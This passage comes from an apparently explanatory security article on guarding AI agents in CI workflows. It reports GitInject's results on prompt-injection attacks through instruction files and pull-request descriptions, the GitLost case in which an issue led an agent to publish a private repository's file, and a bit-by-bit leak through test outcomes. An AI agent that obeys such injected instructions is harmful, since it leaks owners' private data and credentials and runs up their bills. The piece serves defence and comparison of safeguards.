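| Publish | Code that a maintainer has merged | The right to publish tidecal | One release, after a person's approval |

The patch cannot determine which operations the second job performs. This protects the job, which looks like an exception to the rule because it handles an outsider's work, has a write token and changes the repository. If a later version of the job built the patch before opening the pull request, it would run untrusted code with a write token.

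Even the third job's answer can leak a little data. A malicious test that got past the maintainer could pass when a chosen bit of the data was one and fail when it was zero. Each run would reveal one bit, so a thousand-character file, at eight bits per character, would take 8,000 runs. GitHub's threat model for Agentic Workflows excludes hidden channels like this. The risk is small for tide data but would be more serious for a 256-bit signing key, which is one reason to keep such keys out of test jobs.

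Publishing stays in a separate workflow with no shared cache. Agentic Workflows apply a similar rule to the memory an agent keeps between runs, so a run with less trusted input cannot write to the memory that a more trusted run reads. Cline had no such barrier, so its triage job could replace cached dependencies that its nightly release job used.

### What each defence stopped in GitInject

Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these gates on real workflows. They ran five ordinary review tasks and nine attacks, each five times against every defence. Four attacks steal a credential, four corrupt a review, and one runs up the owner's model bill. In each group of four, three attacks use an instruction file and one uses the pull request's description.

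| Defence | Useful tasks completed, out of 5 | Attacks succeeding, out of 9 | What still succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | Everything |
| No stored checkout credential | 5 | 6 | Four corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, the inflated bill |
| Restricted tools | 4 | 5 | Four corrupted reviews, the inflated bill |
| Markdown files removed from the checkout | 4 | 3 | Both attacks through the description, the inflated bill |
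| Trusted authors only | 4 | 0 | Nothing in this set |
| Agent may advise but not merge | 4 | 9 | Everything, though the agent cannot merge |
| First three defences together | 4 | 2 | Corrupted review through the description, the inflated bill |
| First three and trusted authors only | 3 | 0 | Nothing in this set |

The first defence is the checkout setting `persist-credentials: false`, which stops the checkout step from leaving the repository token on disk. In these tests, the setting did not interfere with the reviewing agent, which does not need that copy because the checkout has already finished. A later step that needs the token can receive it separately. The researchers recommend the setting to every project that uses the checkout action, whether or not it uses AI. The setting stopped three of the four credential thefts. The fourth took the Gemini key from the memory of Gemini's own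 program, which the setting does not affect.

Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts, but the agent could no longer do the one review task that needed a shell. Removing Markdown files stopped all six attacks that used instruction files. It would also hide legitimate documentation from the agent, so a project whose contributors often improve its documentation would lose more than the table shows. Each defence alone lost one task, and the two combined also lost only one, which suggests that they failed on the same task.

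The researchers recommend the first three defences together as a baseline for projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions. With all three in place, seven of the nine attacks fail, but one useful task no longer works.

The author filter reaches zero only by refusing everyone outside the trusted list, honest or not. It does not make the agent harder to deceive. The loss of one task in five understates the effect on an open-source project that receives most of its contributions from strangers, since none of those contributions would get a review.

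Limiting the agent to advice did not stop any of the attacks, because none of them needed a merge to steal a credential, spend money or produce a false review. The limit is still worth having because it lets a person disagree with the agent before the change takes effect.

These numbers describe nine chosen attacks on particular workflows and models, and do not estimate how often real attacks would succeed. Isbarov and colleagues left out their two attacks through issues because every defence in the table applies to pull requests. The table is therefore little help in judging a job like tidecal's. For issues, they suggest letting only a project's members start the agent, which would end tidecal's service for strangers.

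### Leaks through permitted channels

In July 2026, researchers at the security company Noma disclosed an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that they called GitLost. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), an attacker without an account in the organisation could obtain private data by posting one issue in a public repository. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* describes a demonstration in which the agent followed instructions in the issue to read a file in a private repository and post its contents as a public comment.

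The agent was allowed to read the private repository and ask for a comment to be posted, so the attack needed neither a stolen token nor write permission in the agent's job. A filter that looks for passwords would not normally reject a README, the introductory file of a project. Separating reading from writing had removed the agent's credentials, but one workflow still combined a stranger's text, private data and a public reply.

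SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* presents this as a vulnerability in the product, while Expert Insights attributes it to how someone had configured the agent. Either way, an agent that answers the public should not be able to read private repositories.

GitHub said in March that it would add rules based on whether a repository was public or private. Its specification of October 1, 2026, describes a default restriction on moving data from private sources to public places. A workflow's author can turn the restriction off, unless the workflow uses a strict mode in which the compiler prevents this. The specification lists the ability to turn it off as a remaining risk, along with secrets in unfamiliar formats that the filters may not recognise.

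### False judgements and outsiders' bills

A capability gate cannot check whether a permitted answer is true. If tidecal's agent may post comments, a stranger may get it to post a wrong one with the correct form, length and target. GitHub accepts in its specification that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. Fixed checks can reduce the effect by restricting the agent to choices from a list, but a code review restricted in this way would be of little use.

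Outsiders can also still make the project pay for model use. Limiting tools does not help, because the provider charges for the model's work before the agent uses any tool. The figures that Isbarov and colleagues give for their largest pull request show where a limit would save most. At $25 per million tokens (the units, about three-quarters of a word each, in which providers measure text), a response of 32,000 tokens costs $0.80. The input accounts for the other $0.31 of the $1.11 total, partly because the agent sends the whole conversation again at each turn. A cap of 4,000 tokens on the response would therefore cut the cost to about $0.41:

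$0.31 + 4,000 × $25 / 1,000,000 = $0.41

A shorter limit on the description would also reduce the input. The text limit in GitHub Agentic Workflows does not help here because it allows half a megabyte, several times more than a pull request's description can hold. A limit on each run also does not limit the number of runs. Tidecal would need a daily budget, which an attacker could use up, leaving honest users without help until the next day.

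### New configuration files and convenient exceptions

A gate that blocks files by name covers only the names its author knows. Removing Markdown files, for example, leaves Gemini CLI's TOML commands and Claude Code Action's custom tools in place, and an agent's next release may add other formats. Removing everything an agent might read as configuration would be safer, but it would also remove the agent's instructions about the project's conventions. The project could supply those instructions from its main branch, where reviewers have already approved them.

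People also loosen many capability gates because they need a job to work. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* says Agentic Workflows ignore pull requests from forks by default, but a workflow author can admit selected forks or all of them. The author can also add domains to the firewall's list or raise the number of permitted requests.

Tidecal would need one such exception from the start. When an agent looks something up in a public repository, Agentic Workflows automatically hide content written by anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that this filter limits what the agent can read, just as the writing job limits what it can export. An agent that helps strangers has to read what they write, so Tidecal would have to lower the filter's setting. It could instead have a maintainer mark an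 issue as approved before the agent sees it, which would turn part of the capability gate into an approval gate.

An exception is less dangerous if it applies to one job and the other limits still hold. Letting tidecal's first job read every issue exposes public code and a metered model, but the same exception in the company's original job would have exposed its model key and internal data. Whoever approves an exception therefore has to look at the whole job, because each setting may seem reasonable by itself.

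### Capability gates and approval gates compared

Meta's rule requires a person's approval, or another reliable check, for an agent that needs all three properties. Approval and capability gates each cover some of what the other misses.

| | Capability gate | Approval gate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that people cannot see | Limits the damage even if nobody notices them | Misses them unless a scanner reveals them |
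| Theft of a credential | Prevents it if the job cannot reach the credential | Prevents it only if the person refuses the run |
| Private data in a permitted reply | Misses it if the job can read the data | Can catch it if a person reads the reply before it appears |
| A false review | Misses it | Prevents it by refusing the run, or catches it if a person checks the code independently |
| Model charges | Limits each run, or the day's total | Prevents them for every run that the person refuses |
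| Cost to the project | Work to set up and maintain, and the loss of some useful tasks | A person's time for every request, and delay for contributors |
| How it weakens over time | Exceptions accumulate, and new software adds new routes | Approving becomes a habit as requests increase |

Setting up separate jobs is mostly one-time work for Tidecal's company, whether it receives ten issues a week or a thousand. But if a person must approve every run, a thousand issues take a hundred times as much attention as ten. This favours capability gates for the frequent, low-value work of reading issues and drafting fixes, and human approval for the few decisions that expose internal data, change the main branch or publish a release.

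Capability gates also depend on who can change their settings. The limits on tidecal's first job are in a workflow file, and anyone who can change that file on the main branch can give the job a secret or a wider token. GitHub's compiler records a fingerprint of each workflow's settings to detect later tampering, but according to its specification, someone who controls the source repository can still change the workflow. The company should therefore require its release engineer's approval for any change to workflow files, even one that only adds a domain to the firewall's list.
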